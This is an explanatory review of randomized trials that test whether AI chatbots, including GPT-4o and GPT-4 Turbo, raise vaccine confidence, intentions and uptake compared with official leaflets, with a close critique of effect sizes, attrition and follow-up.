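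The primary outcome was a hesitancy scale. The table shows how much better the chatbot group scored than the controls, in points on each scale, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | After the course | 3 months later | 6 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitancy scale (10–50, higher = less hesitant) | 0.7 (−1.1 to 2.5) | 0.2 (−1.6 to 2.0) | 0.5 (−1.4 to 2.4) |
| Readiness to be vaccinated (0–10) | 1.4 (0.01 to 2.7) | 0.8 (−0.4 to 1.9) | 0.2 (−0.9 to 1.4) |
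| Vaccine confidence (4–20) | 0.8 (−0.3 to 2.0) | 0.6 (−0.5 to 1.7) | 0.8 (−0.4 to 2.0) |
| Trust in government vaccine information (0–100) | 11.5 (0.03 to 23.0) | 2.4 (−6.8 to 11.6) | 4.3 (−6.4 to 15.0) |

The chatbot had no significant effect on hesitancy at any point. Right after the course, the chatbot group was ahead on readiness (d = 0.52) and on trust in the government's vaccine information (d = 0.54). These are medium-sized effects by Cohen's labels, but both confidence intervals only just exclude zero. Three months later neither difference was significant, and after six months the readiness gap had almost disappeared, partly because the controls had become readier too. The chatbot group's lead in confidence was about as large at six months as at the end of the course, but the trial was too small to distinguish it from zero.

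When results are this borderline, small decisions in the analysis matter a lot. Li and colleagues removed "the 30% top outliers" of the outcomes, which could mean the highest 30% of all scores or the most extreme 30% of scores already flagged as outliers. If the course made a few people much readier, removing their scores would hide part of its effect. If a few controls became much readier on their own, removing their scores would create a false difference between the groups.

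Removing extreme scores also narrows the spread, which inflates d. The standard deviation for trust across all 177 people was 26.8 at the start of the trial. Dividing the 11.5-point gap by that figure gives a d of 0.43 instead of 0.54.

The definition of completers raises a similar problem. Li and colleagues call their analysis intention-to-treat, but they also write that they counted people who finished at least two of the five modules as completers and included them in the analysis. If they excluded everyone who finished fewer, they reintroduced the bias that an intention-to-treat analysis is meant to prevent. Adherence was lower in the chatbot group (76% of required sessions) than among controls (89%). The two-module rule could also dilute the effect, since someone could qualify without reaching the module on myths.

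When an answer was missing, Li and colleagues used the person's last recorded one, which assumes that people's views stopped changing when they stopped replying. They report that an analysis of only the people with complete data supported their findings.

Interviews with 14 of the chatbot users suggest why readiness could rise while hesitancy did not change. By the time they took the course, the worst of the pandemic had passed. Several people felt better informed about which vaccine they would choose, but they saw no reason to have another dose unless the virus got worse or the government required it. One had been vaccinated only because it was compulsory and expected to have another dose only if that was compulsory too. The hesitancy scale also covered vaccines in general, so it may not have detected a change of mind about COVID-19 vaccines.

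Auricle also asked users to rate their readiness each week, and these ratings were much higher than those in the trial's questionnaires. The average rose from about 6 to 7.5 out of 10 in the chat, while the chatbot group's questionnaire score rose from 2.7 to 4.5 on a scale of the same length. Part of the gap may come from timing, since Auricle asked at the end of a conversation and only people who got that far could answer. People may also have given the chatbot the answers they thought were expected. A health agency that judged its chatbot by ratings collected in the chat would probably overrate it.

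The trial results also don't show how much of the effect came from Auricle and how much from the rest of the course. Li and colleagues suggest that the rise in trust came from the module on the government's handling of the pandemic. Some users found the conversations long and repetitive, and one described the chatbot as stuck in a loop.

### Pooling the trials

Single trials this small cannot settle much, so it makes sense to combine them. *Effectiveness of chatbots in increasing uptake, intention, and attitudes* (2024) reviewed 12 studies published from 2019 to 2023 and pooled six randomized trials in a meta-analysis, a weighted average of their results. The pooled standardized mean difference, which can be read like Cohen's d, was 0.34 for attitudes (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.55) and 0.11 for intentions (−0.13 to 0.34).

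If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.34 means a randomly chosen chatbot user has a better attitude than a randomly chosen control about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbot did nothing. On a scale from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 30, this effect would be a gain of about 10 points. The estimated gain in intentions would be about 3 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 4 to a gain of 10.

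The evidence that chatbots change attitudes is fairly good. For intentions, the trials are compatible with a useful gain, no effect or a slight loss. The pooled figures don't establish that chatbots change attitudes but not intentions, because the two intervals overlap from 0.13 to 0.34 and an effect in that range would fit both results.

Still, there are good reasons to expect intentions to change less than confidence. Confidence can rise without intention, as some of the Hong Kong interviews suggest. Many of the COVID-19 trials also took place while mandates or the news were already pushing people towards a decision, leaving less for a chatbot to change. The French experiment fit this pattern, with a larger coefficient for attitudes than for intentions. The Hong Kong course fit less well, since readiness rose for a while but hesitancy did not improve.

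The six trials also differed in their chatbots, comparators, populations and stage of the pandemic, so their average effect may not predict what any particular chatbot would achieve. For example, one trial compared a scripted chatbot with a paragraph of text, while another compared a week of chatbot use on WhatsApp with no intervention.

The 2024 estimate seems to be the newest one specific to vaccines, and its studies stop in 2023, before most LLM trials had reported. *Exploring Chatbot contributions to enhancing vaccine literacy and uptake* (2024) is later, but it is a scoping review, which maps the research on a topic and does not normally pool effects. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pools experiments that compare how well LLM and human messages persuade people on any subject. The average difference was practically zero (0.02, with an interval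 from −0.05 to 0.09). That gives little reason to assume that replacing expert-written answers with an LLM's would by itself make a vaccine chatbot much more persuasive, although the averages could hide differences between settings.

In *Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism*, an experiment on COVID-19 vaccines, 743 vaccine sceptics either had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT or read a fact sheet on vaccine myths. The conversation reduced their confidence in their sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and their intention to refuse a COVID-19 vaccine by 4.3%, while the fact sheet reduced each by less than 1.9%. The two were about equally effective against specific false claims. Neither significantly affected scepticism about vaccines in general.

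## Does an AI conversation beat an official leaflet, and does the effect last?

The fact sheet in that experiment was about vaccine myths. Health agencies already publish broader pages on what a vaccine prevents, how safe it is and where to get it, and two large HPV trials have compared chatbots with similar material. In both, people who read the official text became about as willing to vaccinate a child as people who talked to an LLM. Parents in one of the trials answered questions again 15 and 45 days later. By day 15, both groups had lost more than half of their initial gain.

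### The Pennsylvania trial

*Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, 2026) gives the final results of the Pennsylvania trial. From March to May 2025, the researchers recruited 1,297 parents online, 825 in the United States, 431 in the United Kingdom and 41 in Canada. Each had a child aged 11 to 17 (12 to 17 in the UK) who, as far as the parent knew, had not had the HPV vaccine.

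On average, the parents put their chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100. Of 13 possible reasons for holding back, they rated side effects highest (70 out of 100), followed by the view that vaccination is a family decision (68) and the child not being sexually active (65). "Not believing in vaccinations" scored only 32. So most of these parents had fairly common doubts about one vaccine, and a general leaflet ought to handle those doubts well.

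The team divided the parents into four groups of about 324. One group got no message, and another read government web pages, which differed by country. American parents read two persuasive pages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), with facts such as an 88% fall in infections with the main cancer-causing types among teenage girls. The British page, from the National Health Service, is mostly practical and covers side effects, doses and where to get the vaccine.

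The other two groups talked to GPT-4o. The team gave both versions of the chatbot the same instructions, but added a sentence for the second version that limited each reply to three short, conversational sentences. The default version wrote about 820 words per conversation and the short-reply version about 370. Parents typed around 60 words to either version.

These parents saw an introductory screen that described AI as "neutral and nonjudgmental", although the researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade them. This description may have made them more receptive than people who knew the chatbot's purpose.

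About two weeks passed between the first survey and the intervention. An earlier version of the paper, *Conversations with AI Chatbots Increase Short-Term Vaccine Intentions But Do Not Outperform Standard Public Health Messaging* (2025), gives a median of 13.8 days between completing the two surveys. The delay is a strength because a parent who answers a question, chats for three minutes and then sees the same question again can easily guess which way the researchers hope the answer will change. After two weeks, few people remember their exact answer. The group with no message averaged about 26 the first time and 27 the second, so the wait and the repeated question changed very little by themselves.

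The table shows how far each group's intention exceeded that of the no-message group, in points out of 100 with 95% confidence intervals, after adjusting for the first survey.

| Group | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government pages | 13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) |
| Default chatbot | 12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.7 (−0.05 to 7.5) |
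| Short-reply chatbot | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) |

All three clearly had an immediate effect, with a Cohen's d of 0.53 for the pages, 0.48 for the default chatbot and 0.33 for the short-reply chatbot. The default chatbot's effect was 1.4 points smaller than that of the pages, but the interval ran from about 6 points smaller to 3 points larger. The short-reply chatbot's effect was 5 points smaller, with an interval that excludes zero (0.7 to 9.4 points smaller). Even the parents who had read the pages averaged only 43 out of 100 afterwards.

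The team was surprised that the short-reply chatbot performed poorly, since an informal style usually makes a chatbot seem more like a person. Parents rated it less empathetic and less useful than the default chatbot. It also gave them less than half as much text, so the trial can't show whether its tone or its brevity was responsible.

None of the interventions changed parents' intentions about flu or COVID-19 vaccines, their general vaccine hesitancy or their donations to an immunization charity. American parents could also click a link to book an appointment, but too few did (none in the group that read the pages) for a useful comparison.

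#### Who went missing

Before the first measurement, 19% of chatbot users dropped out, compared with 13% of page readers. If the chatbot users who left were mostly parents the model had annoyed, the results would make the chatbots look more effective than they were.

The records suggest a more ordinary explanation for at least part of the loss. Of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot, 53 never opened the survey that contained it, and another 76 opened the survey but left no recoverable conversation. Sehgal and colleagues note that this could happen if, for example, a parent quit before the chatbot loaded. They had warned parents that a reply could take up to 30 seconds. The 76 may also include parents who left partway through an argument with the chatbot.

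Across all four groups, the parents who dropped out had begun with about the same intention to vaccinate as those who stayed (27 against 28), but they were slightly more hesitant about vaccines in general and used AI less often. The three interventions ranked in the same order however the team handled the missing data. Among the 930 parents who completed everything and passed all the quality checks, the gains over no message were 12.3 points for the pages, 10.3 for the default chatbot and 7.1 for the short-reply one.

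### What was left after 45 days

By day 15, the initial effect on parents' intentions had shrunk by 55% for both the pages and the short-reply chatbot, and by 73% for the default chatbot. The averages then hardly changed through day 45. Parents weren't surveyed on day 2 or day 7, so the early drop could have happened within hours or over a week.

Some of the decline may be due to the timing of the first measurement rather than forgetting. Minutes after reading or chatting, the arguments are fresh and parents may still want to give the answer that seems expected. Both influences would be much weaker two weeks later. If so, the first measurement overstated how much parents had been persuaded, and the later figures are closer to the real effect.

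The trial gives much less support to the idea that only reading has a lasting effect. Guntuku told Penn Engineering that a short read of a CDC page held up at least as well as a conversation, and that "the effect actually lasted longer". At 45 days, only the pages had a statistically significant effect against no message (d = 0.17), but the default chatbot missed significance by just a twentieth of a point. In direct comparisons, the pages led the default chatbot by 2.2 points and the short-reply chatbot by 2.9, but neither lead was significant. The confidence interval for the pages against the default chatbot runs from 6.1 points in the pages' favour to about 1.8 in the chatbot's.

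The 15-day results changed between versions of the paper, which is another reason for caution. In the earlier analysis of 930 parents, neither chatbot had a detectable effect. In the published analysis of all 1,297, the short-reply chatbot had one and the default chatbot did not, although their effects differed by only half a point. When effects are this small, a slight difference can determine whether one is reported as lasting.

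The values of d also exaggerate the fading, because the team divided the effect in points by a spread of about 25 on the first day and about 35 at day 45. The pages' effect fell by two thirds in d, from 0.53 to 0.17, but by 56% in points. Measured against the first day's spread, the 45-day effect would be 0.23.

The team also recorded an intention of 100 for any parent whose child had been vaccinated by the follow-up. This is reasonable, since those parents had already had their child vaccinated, but it mixes intentions with vaccinations. By day 45, 82 parents reported that their child had received at least one dose. Excluding them reduces the default chatbot's 45-day effect from 3.7 points to 1.5 and the pages' effect from 5.9 to 4.1. These smaller figures are biased too, because they leave out any parents the chatbot or pages had persuaded to vaccinate.

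No intervention significantly increased reported vaccination. Compared with no message, the odds of vaccination by day 45 were 1.57 times as high with the pages, 1.72 times with the default chatbot and 1.14 times with the short-reply chatbot. These estimates are very imprecise because so few vaccinations were reported. The default chatbot's interval runs from 0.89 to 3.31, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in the odds to a tripling. Timing may also have mattered, since a British parent who changed her mind in April might have had to wait for the school's next vaccination session.

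Sehgal and colleagues fell short of their target of 431 parents per group, and they warn that this especially weakens the later results. They planned for an effect size of d = 0.10. By the standard formula, a study needs about 2,600 people in each of two groups to have a 95% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Even the full sample would therefore have been too small to detect a difference between the chatbot and the leaflet at day 45 unless it was fairly large.

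If the effect of the pages really did last longer, one simple reason could be that parents were able to reread them. The pages are public, whereas the chatbot was available only during the survey. An agency that left its chatbot online would remove that disadvantage.

Other studies don't settle how long a conversation's effect should last. In the conspiracy experiment the change held for two months, while the gain in readiness that Li and colleagues measured in Hong Kong had nearly vanished after six. A parent's intention to vaccinate has more opportunity to weaken than a change of mind about whether 9/11 was an inside job, which requires no further action. The parent still has to make an appointment, and may have a busy month or a doubtful spouse. The Pennsylvania trial gives little support to Costello's expectation that learning new facts makes a change durable, because the conversation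 and the leaflet both provided facts and the effects of both shrank.

### The GPT-4 Turbo trial

*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* had many more participants but no comparable follow-up. In October 2025, Xu and colleagues recruited 7,368 Americans through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for survey participants. Some had eligible, unvaccinated children, while others had no children yet and answered about children they might have in the future. All had rated their intention to vaccinate below 75 out of 100.

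One group talked to GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to persuade them, and another got a CDC brochure. The control group talked to the model about something unrelated to vaccines. This is a better control than no conversation, since people might give warmer answers just because they enjoyed chatting with an AI.

Compared with that control group, people who had the vaccine conversation raised their intentions by 9.73 points for sons and 7.72 for daughters. People who got the brochure raised theirs by 8.04 and 5.51. The chatbot's advantage was therefore:

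- for sons, 9.73 − 8.04 = 1.69 points (p = .268)
- for daughters, 7.72 − 5.51 = 2.21 points (p = .120)

The p-values mean that if the chatbot and the brochure were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 27% of the time for sons and 12% for daughters, well above the usual 5% threshold. We can also use the p-values to calculate 95% confidence intervals. For sons, a p of .268 puts the 1.69-point estimate 1.11 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 1.69 ÷ 1.11, or about 1.5 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from roughly −1.3 to 4.7. The same steps give −0.6 to 5.0 for daughters.

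Both intervals include zero, so the trial does not show that the chatbot is superior. The two results also do not independently support each other, because largely the same people answered about sons and daughters, and a chance shift in their answers about one probably affected their answers about the other.

Concluding that the chatbot and the leaflet are equally effective would be just as wrong. To show that, researchers would have to choose in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then find that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of plus or minus 3 points, none of the comparisons so far would show equivalence. GPT-4 Turbo's true advantage might be zero, or it might be 4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 2 points, a trial would need roughly four times as many people.

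Combining the trials narrows the range somewhat. The default chatbot in Pennsylvania did 1.4 points worse than the official text, and GPT-4 Turbo did about 2 points better. Weighting each result by its precision gives the chatbots an advantage of about 1 point, with an interval from −1.4 to 3.5. This rough calculation ignores the differences between the two samples and leaves out the short-reply chatbot, which would lower the figure. Still, it suggests that a single conversation with these models is unlikely to have a large advantage over official text.

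#### Large jumps

Xu and colleagues also report that the chatbot was significantly more likely than the brochure to produce large increases, such as those of more than 30 points. Suppose a brochure raises the scores of 40 people in 100 by 20 points each, and a chatbot raises the scores of 20 people in 100 by 40 points each. The average gain is 8 points in both cases. But if people book an appointment only after a gain of at least 40 points, the chatbot would lead to more vaccinations.

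This is the most interesting result in the chatbot's favour, but it needs another trial before anyone relies on it. The team chose this analysis after collecting the data, so the result may be partly due to chance. People who move a slider a long way might also be the ones most eager to please, and without later measurements nobody knows whether the large jumps lasted. The Pennsylvania team has published its anonymized data, so other researchers could check whether the chatbot also does better in that data at the same 30-point threshold.

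#### Attrition and accuracy

In the Xu trial, 11.9% of the people assigned to the vaccine conversation dropped out, compared with 14.2% of those assigned to the brochure and 5.1% of the controls. The dropout rate was slightly higher for the brochure than for the chatbot, the reverse of what happened in Pennsylvania, but the difference wasn't significant. The results held when the team assumed that everyone who dropped out kept their original intention. That assumption is fairly conservative because it treats the conversation and brochure as having no effect on those people. It would still make the conversation look better than it was if the conversation had put some of them off vaccination.

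The team also had a separate AI model with web search check all 15,559 factual claims that GPT-4 Turbo had made, scoring each from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. The median score was 100 and the mean was 95.4. About 62 claims (0.4%) were medically inaccurate. Since so few were medically wrong, many of the lost points probably reflect loose wording or inexact figures.

Checking every claim is much more thorough than the Pennsylvania review, in which a clinician read 50 replies and found no errors. Another model had selected those replies for being rich in evidence, so they weren't a random sample of the chatbot's replies. But an AI checker may make some of the same mistakes as the model it is checking. Neither method would catch an answer that is accurate but leaves out something the parent needed to know.

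### An earlier preprint that favoured the chatbot

Sehgal and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues as having found the opposite result, that a GPT-4-based chatbot raised parents' intentions more than a CDC brochure did. They are describing an earlier version of the preprint, in whose title Xu and colleagues claimed that AI dialogues "effectively address parents' concerns". Sehgal and colleagues had consulted that version by April 2025, six months before Xu and colleagues recruited the 7,368 people, so the earlier result must come from different participants.

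Anyone who cites this work as proof that a chatbot beats a leaflet is therefore relying on a finding that the same team's newer trial did not reproduce. The chatbot did better in that trial too, but its advantage was not distinguishable from zero. This often happens when a real effect is small, because the first study to reach significance tends to be one in which chance has exaggerated the effect.

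The design differences that Sehgal and colleagues use to explain the contrast probably did help the chatbot in the earlier trial. But the two teams' newest results are compatible, so there is now less disagreement to explain.

### What would count as a fair comparison?

The two trials still differ in ways that affect what a health agency can learn from them. The table's details about the earlier version of Xu and colleagues' work come from Sehgal and colleagues' description of it.

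| | Pennsylvania trial | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Official comparator | Government web pages for the parent's country | CDC brochure |
| Other control | No message | Conversation with the model on an unrelated topic |
| Exposure time | At least 3 minutes for pages and chatbots | Brief conversation; in the earlier version, much longer with the chatbot than with the brochure |
| Gap between baseline and treatment | About two weeks | None in the earlier version, which used a single session |
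| Attrition | No message 10%, pages 13%, each chatbot 19% | Unrelated conversation 5.1%, brochure 14.2%, vaccine conversation 11.9% |
| Follow-up | 15 and 45 days | None reported |

Defenders of chatbots have most reason to dispute the three-minute minimum, which Sehgal concedes may have favoured the pages. If people normally skim leaflets but engage with conversations, a trial that forces them to read removes the chatbot's main advantage.

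We can estimate how large that advantage would need to be, because the effect on everyone who is offered something is roughly the share who use it multiplied by its effect on those who do. In the immediate results from Pennsylvania, the effect was 13.5 points for the pages and 12.1 for the default chatbot. If 40 in 100 parents would read the pages properly, the chatbot would match the pages' overall effect once 45 in 100 were willing to talk to it. On the 45-day estimates, it would need 63. On Xu and colleagues' figures for sons, where the chatbot did slightly better, 33 would be enough. So modest differences in how many people use each one could decide which has the larger overall effect. Neither trial measured those differences, because the researchers gave participants their task and paid them for it.

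Once they had started, parents spent an average of just over five minutes with the default chatbot and about four with the pages, in both cases longer than they had to. They found the chatbot more empathetic than the pages, but no more useful. In the earlier analysis, 265 of 271 readers said they had read the pages carefully, which is not how most people read health information on a phone.

Sceptics can argue that the minimum also helped the chatbot. Typing questions to a chatbot takes more effort than glancing at a page, and a parent with no interest in the vaccine has no obvious reason to start. A parent who looks at a leaflet for twenty seconds might at least see that the vaccine prevents cancer. A nurse can also hand a parent a leaflet. The extra minute that parents spent with the default chatbot did not produce a larger effect.

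On balance, the defence is a good reason not to treat the Pennsylvania result as a forecast for an agency's website, but it is not evidence that chatbots would do better there. Settling the question would take a trial in which a clinic sends half its parents a link to a chatbot and half a link to the official page, lets them ignore it, and counts everyone in the results.

#### Conversation or just better text?

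A bowel cancer trial that Sehgal and colleagues cite, and that several of them worked on, suggests that a leaflet may not represent written text in general. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 915 Americans aged 45 to 75, none of whom had ever completed screening, to one of four groups. The first got no message, the second got patient materials written by experts, the third read a single AI-written message tailored to their demographic characteristics, and the fourth talked to a chatbot that used motivational interviewing.

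In this trial AI did beat the professionals' text: intention to do a stool test rose by about 13 points in both AI groups, compared with 7.5 for the expert materials. But the chatbot was not significantly better than the single AI message, even though people spent three minutes longer on it. The gain seems to have come from the writing or the tailoring, with little detectable benefit from the conversation itself.

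For colonoscopy, both AI versions did better than no message but no better than the expert materials. Sehgal and colleagues later wrote that the chatbot did not affect colonoscopy intentions, but they left out the comparison with no message.

These results make it harder to generalize from HPV. Official pages on the HPV vaccine may be good, and they deal with questions that many parents share. Where the existing leaflet is poor, a chatbot could easily beat it, but so might an AI-written page, which costs less to run and can be checked by an expert before anyone reads it. The COVID-19 experiment in which ChatGPT outperformed a myth sheet doesn't rule this out, because no group in it read a well-written text by the same model.

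Neither HPV trial had a group that got both the official text and a chatbot, so these trials did not test whether a chatbot further helps parents who have already read the official advice.

### Newer models

The two trials tested GPT-4 Turbo, from 2023, and GPT-4o, from 2024, which newer models have since superseded. No trial comparing a newer model with an official vaccine leaflet seems to have published results yet, so the near-tie has been shown only for these two models, used for a few minutes with the instructions they were given.

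A newer model might be better at drawing out a parent's real worries, or at finding the nearest clinic with the vaccine in stock. Accuracy has less room to improve, because GPT-4 Turbo already made few serious errors. If much of the persuasion comes from clear, relevant text, an agency could also use the newer model to improve its leaflet, and the gap between chatbot and leaflet might stay small.

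At least two relevant trials are planned. According to the University of Maryland, Nan's team will compare its HPV chatbot with a standard CDC pamphlet in a national online sample of parents, then run a second trial in Baltimore clinics, including paediatricians' offices. The clinic trial should give a better idea of whether parents use a chatbot when they aren't being paid to complete a survey.

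The other, registered as *Effectiveness of Large Language Model-Based Chatbot Among Female University Students* (2025), also includes parents of girls in junior high school. Its four groups get a chatbot with educational videos, the chatbot alone, the videos alone, or nothing. This design can show whether a conversation still helps people who have already had the information in another form. The trial's primary aim is to measure vaccination rates.

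## Do chatbots get more people vaccinated?

Several trials have counted vaccinations as well as measuring opinions, and in most of them the chatbot group had more vaccinations. The gain ranges from about 1 extra vaccination per 100 people to 66, which is hard to believe. But these chatbots also told people where to go, asked them to pick a date or came with repeated reminders, so the gains are weak evidence that conversation persuades people to get vaccinated. The Pennsylvania trial, which tested little besides conversation, found no significant effect on vaccination.

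### The Chinese school trial

In the first half of 2024, Hou and colleagues tested their GPT-4 chatbot with parents from ten middle schools in a district of Shanghai and in urban and rural parts of Anhui province. Families there pay for the HPV vaccine themselves, and nationally fewer than 5% of girls aged 9 to 14 had received it. From 180 classes, the team recruited parents whose daughters had not received or booked the vaccine, then assigned half the classes to the chatbot and half to usual care.

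For two weeks, parents in the chatbot classes could use the chatbot in the messaging app WeChat or in a browser, and coordinators sent them the link every four days. The typical parent logged in once and asked 12 questions. Parents in the other classes received only the existing local HPV vaccine promotion, and got access to the chatbot after the trial.

The main outcome was whether a girl had received the vaccine, or her parent had booked it, within the two weeks. The table shows vaccinations and bookings separately.

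| Outcome after two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) | Extra per 100 parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated (official records) | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 1.2 |
| Appointment booked (parent's report) | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) | 4.1 |
| Either | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) | 5.3 |

After adjustment for differences between families, parents in the chatbot group were 3.85 times as likely to have vaccinated or booked (95% confidence interval 2.48 to 5.97). But most of the 92 successes were bookings. On these figures, a health service would have to offer the chatbot to about 19 parents to get one extra booking or vaccination, and to about 81 to get one extra vaccination within two weeks.

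Counting appointments made sense because most parents wanted the imported vaccine that covers nine types of the virus, which is so scarce that families often wait half a year or longer for it. A mother who decided on the first day could not have got it for her daughter within the trial. But China has no unified booking system, so the team had to rely on what parents reported, and a parent who has had several messages from researchers might describe a vague enquiry as a booking. Some families will also change their minds or run short of money during the wait. If half the girls with appointments in each group eventually had the vaccine, the gain would be about 3.3 vaccinations per 100 parents.

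Two weeks is also too short to tell whether the chatbot led to more vaccinations or only earlier ones. A parent who booked in March because of the chatbot might otherwise have booked in June. Once the control group had the chatbot too, a later comparison of the groups could not show which had happened.

#### The missing parents

The team excluded 633 parents from its analysis, mostly because it had lost contact with them or because the person who answered the second survey did not match the person who answered the first. Both groups lost about the same share of parents, 309 of 1,603 in the chatbot group and 324 of 1,701 in the control group. If none of these parents vaccinated or booked, the difference between the groups in vaccinations and bookings combined falls from 5.3 to 4.3 per 100 parents, and the difference in vaccinations alone falls from 1.2 to 1.0.

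Only an unusual pattern of dropout could remove the main effect entirely. Even if none of the missing parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated or booked, 73 of the 324 missing control parents (about 23%) would have had to do so. Under 2% of the control parents who stayed in the trial did.

The vaccination count on its own is less certain, because it depends on 18 girls. Parents in the same class also behaved more alike than the team had expected (an intracluster correlation of 0.113 instead of 0.05), perhaps because they talk to each other. After a rough correction for this, chance is still an unlikely explanation for the difference between 17 and 1, but the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 1.2 per 100.

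The team also changed its plan for parents' willingness to vaccinate, which was originally one of two main outcomes. The final protocol of February 2024 made it a secondary one. Hou and colleagues explain that they had by then secured access to vaccination records, so they no longer needed to rely on willingness. They made the change after a pilot had begun but before formal enrolment. Vaccination or booking was a main outcome in both versions, so the change didn't create the positive result. But it did mean that the null result on willingness was a secondary finding instead of one of the two main results.

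### More appointments without more confidence

The share of parents willing to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, from 74% to 71% with the chatbot and from 72% to 68% without it. The team counted anyone who had booked or vaccinated as strongly willing, which should have favored the chatbot group. High confidence in the vaccine rose by 5 percentage points with the chatbot and 2.5 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet 49.1% of parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% in the control group.

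The 92 bookings and vaccinations in the chatbot group could all have come from parents who were already willing to vaccinate, without anyone changing their mind about the vaccine. Before the trial, 961 of the group's 1,294 parents were willing but had not booked. If fewer than one in ten of them acted, that would account for all 92.

It is less clear why the willing parents acted. Information may have helped, since the chatbot's database covered clinic locations and how to make an appointment, and parents in the chatbot group gained 0.7 points more than controls on a ten-question test about HPV. But parents who got more information from the chatbot did not clearly act more often. Among users who asked more than ten questions, 6.3% had their child vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 7.4% of those who asked fewer. Time spent and the number of topics made no significant difference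 either.

Of the parents who used the chatbot more than twice, 9.2% vaccinated or booked a vaccination, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Each visit may have nudged parents to act, or parents who had already decided to book may have come back to ask how.

The reminders are a serious alternative to both explanations, because only the chatbot group got them. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that three or four messages in two weeks may have kept the vaccine on parents' minds. Their published counts give another reason to suspect this. Of the 1,051 parents in the chatbot group whom the team could match to a recorded conversation, 69 (6.6%) vaccinated or booked, compared with 23 (9.5%) of the 243 parents it could not match.

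If the conversation alone caused the effect, parents who never had one should have acted about as rarely as the controls, at 1.8%. Some of the 243 probably used the chatbot but gave details that didn't match, or had their spouse use it, so these numbers aren't conclusive. Still, they are what one would expect if the messages caused a fair share of the effect. A better test would have sent the control group links to an ordinary web page about HPV just as often.

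#### What a reminder does by itself

A trial in Argentina came closer to that test. *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina* (Brown, Barrera and colleagues, 2024) reports on 249,705 adults in Chaco, a poor north-eastern province, who were due another COVID-19 vaccine dose. One third were randomly assigned to get no message, one third to get a single WhatsApp message encouraging them to have the dose, and one third to get a WhatsApp chatbot.

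The chatbot told people they were eligible, found their nearest vaccination centre, asked them to choose a day, reminded them the evening before and sent directions. Users replied by picking from menus, and the chatbot did not try to address doubts about the vaccine.

According to health ministry records, 0.70% of the people who got no message had the dose within four weeks. The chatbot raised this by 1.56 percentage points. The single reminder message raised it by 0.57 points, more than a third of the chatbot's effect.

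The message multiplied vaccinations by about 1.8. If the reminders in the Chinese trial had the same effect, they would have raised the vaccination rate from the control group's 1.8% to about 3.3%, well short of the chatbot group's 7.1%. The comparison is rough because the Chinese parents got several messages, which were about a chatbot rather than a vaccine. But it suggests that reminders explain part of the Chinese result and practical help explains much of the rest. Persuasion is the least likely explanation because willingness did not rise.

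Chaco also shows how people use a chatbot when nobody pays them to. Of the 83,235 people in the chatbot group, about a quarter clicked past the first message and 3,705 (4.5%) got as far as choosing a day. The chatbot led to about 1,300 extra vaccinations, at an estimated $46 each. Brown and colleagues excluded everyone who had never had a COVID-19 vaccine, because they thought such people would not benefit. Their trial therefore can't show what a chatbot does for people who are against vaccination.

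### Three trials in Hong Kong

Three Hong Kong trials found much larger gains. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* reports a trial of a chatbot that matches its content to how ready each person is to have the vaccine. Several of the same researchers had tried a simpler version for flu, described in *Chatbot-Delivered Online Intervention to Promote Seasonal Influenza Vaccination During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2023). Another Hong Kong team tested a chatbot with adults from Pakistan, India and Nepal and reported the results in *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Wong, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

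| | Pneumococcal, age 65+ | Flu, age 65+ | Flu, South Asian adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot group received | Tailored content monthly (four sessions), with live answers | Tailored 3-minute videos every two weeks (four sessions) | Messages and reminders twice a week for four weeks, with a chatbot for questions |
| Control group received | Standard 3-minute video from a chatbot, same schedule | Standard 2-minute video from a chatbot, same schedule | Usual social services, no vaccine messages |
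| Vaccinated, chatbot group | 55 of 187 (29.4%) | 100 of 198 (50.5%) | 208 of 306 (68.0%) |
| Vaccinated, control group | 35 of 187 (18.7%) | 70 of 198 (35.3%) | 6 of 304 (2.0%) |
| Extra per 100 people | 10.7 | 15.2 | 66.0 |
| Measured | 12 months after the sessions | 6 months after the sessions | 3 months after the messages |
| Evidence of vaccination | Photo of receipt | Photo of receipt | Vaccination record |

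#### Older adults

The pneumococcal trial is the most convincing of the three because its control group also received so much information and support. The standard video had the same presenter, a doctor, and the same length as the tailored ones, and it gave the main facts that the government publicizes, including that the vaccine is free. Controls could also ask questions, though staff took between half an hour and a day to reply. The difference therefore can't be due simply to having a chatbot or hearing about the vaccine four times.

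Everyone who reported a vaccination sent a photo of the receipt. The team used multiple imputation to estimate outcomes for people who dropped out (16.6% of the hybrid group and 13.4% of the controls). Because the follow-up lasted a year, the chatbot probably didn't just bring forward vaccinations that would have happened soon anyway. But the size of the benefit is uncertain because there were only 90 vaccinations in total. The team estimates one extra vaccination for every 9.4 people offered the hybrid chatbot (confidence interval 5 to 48).

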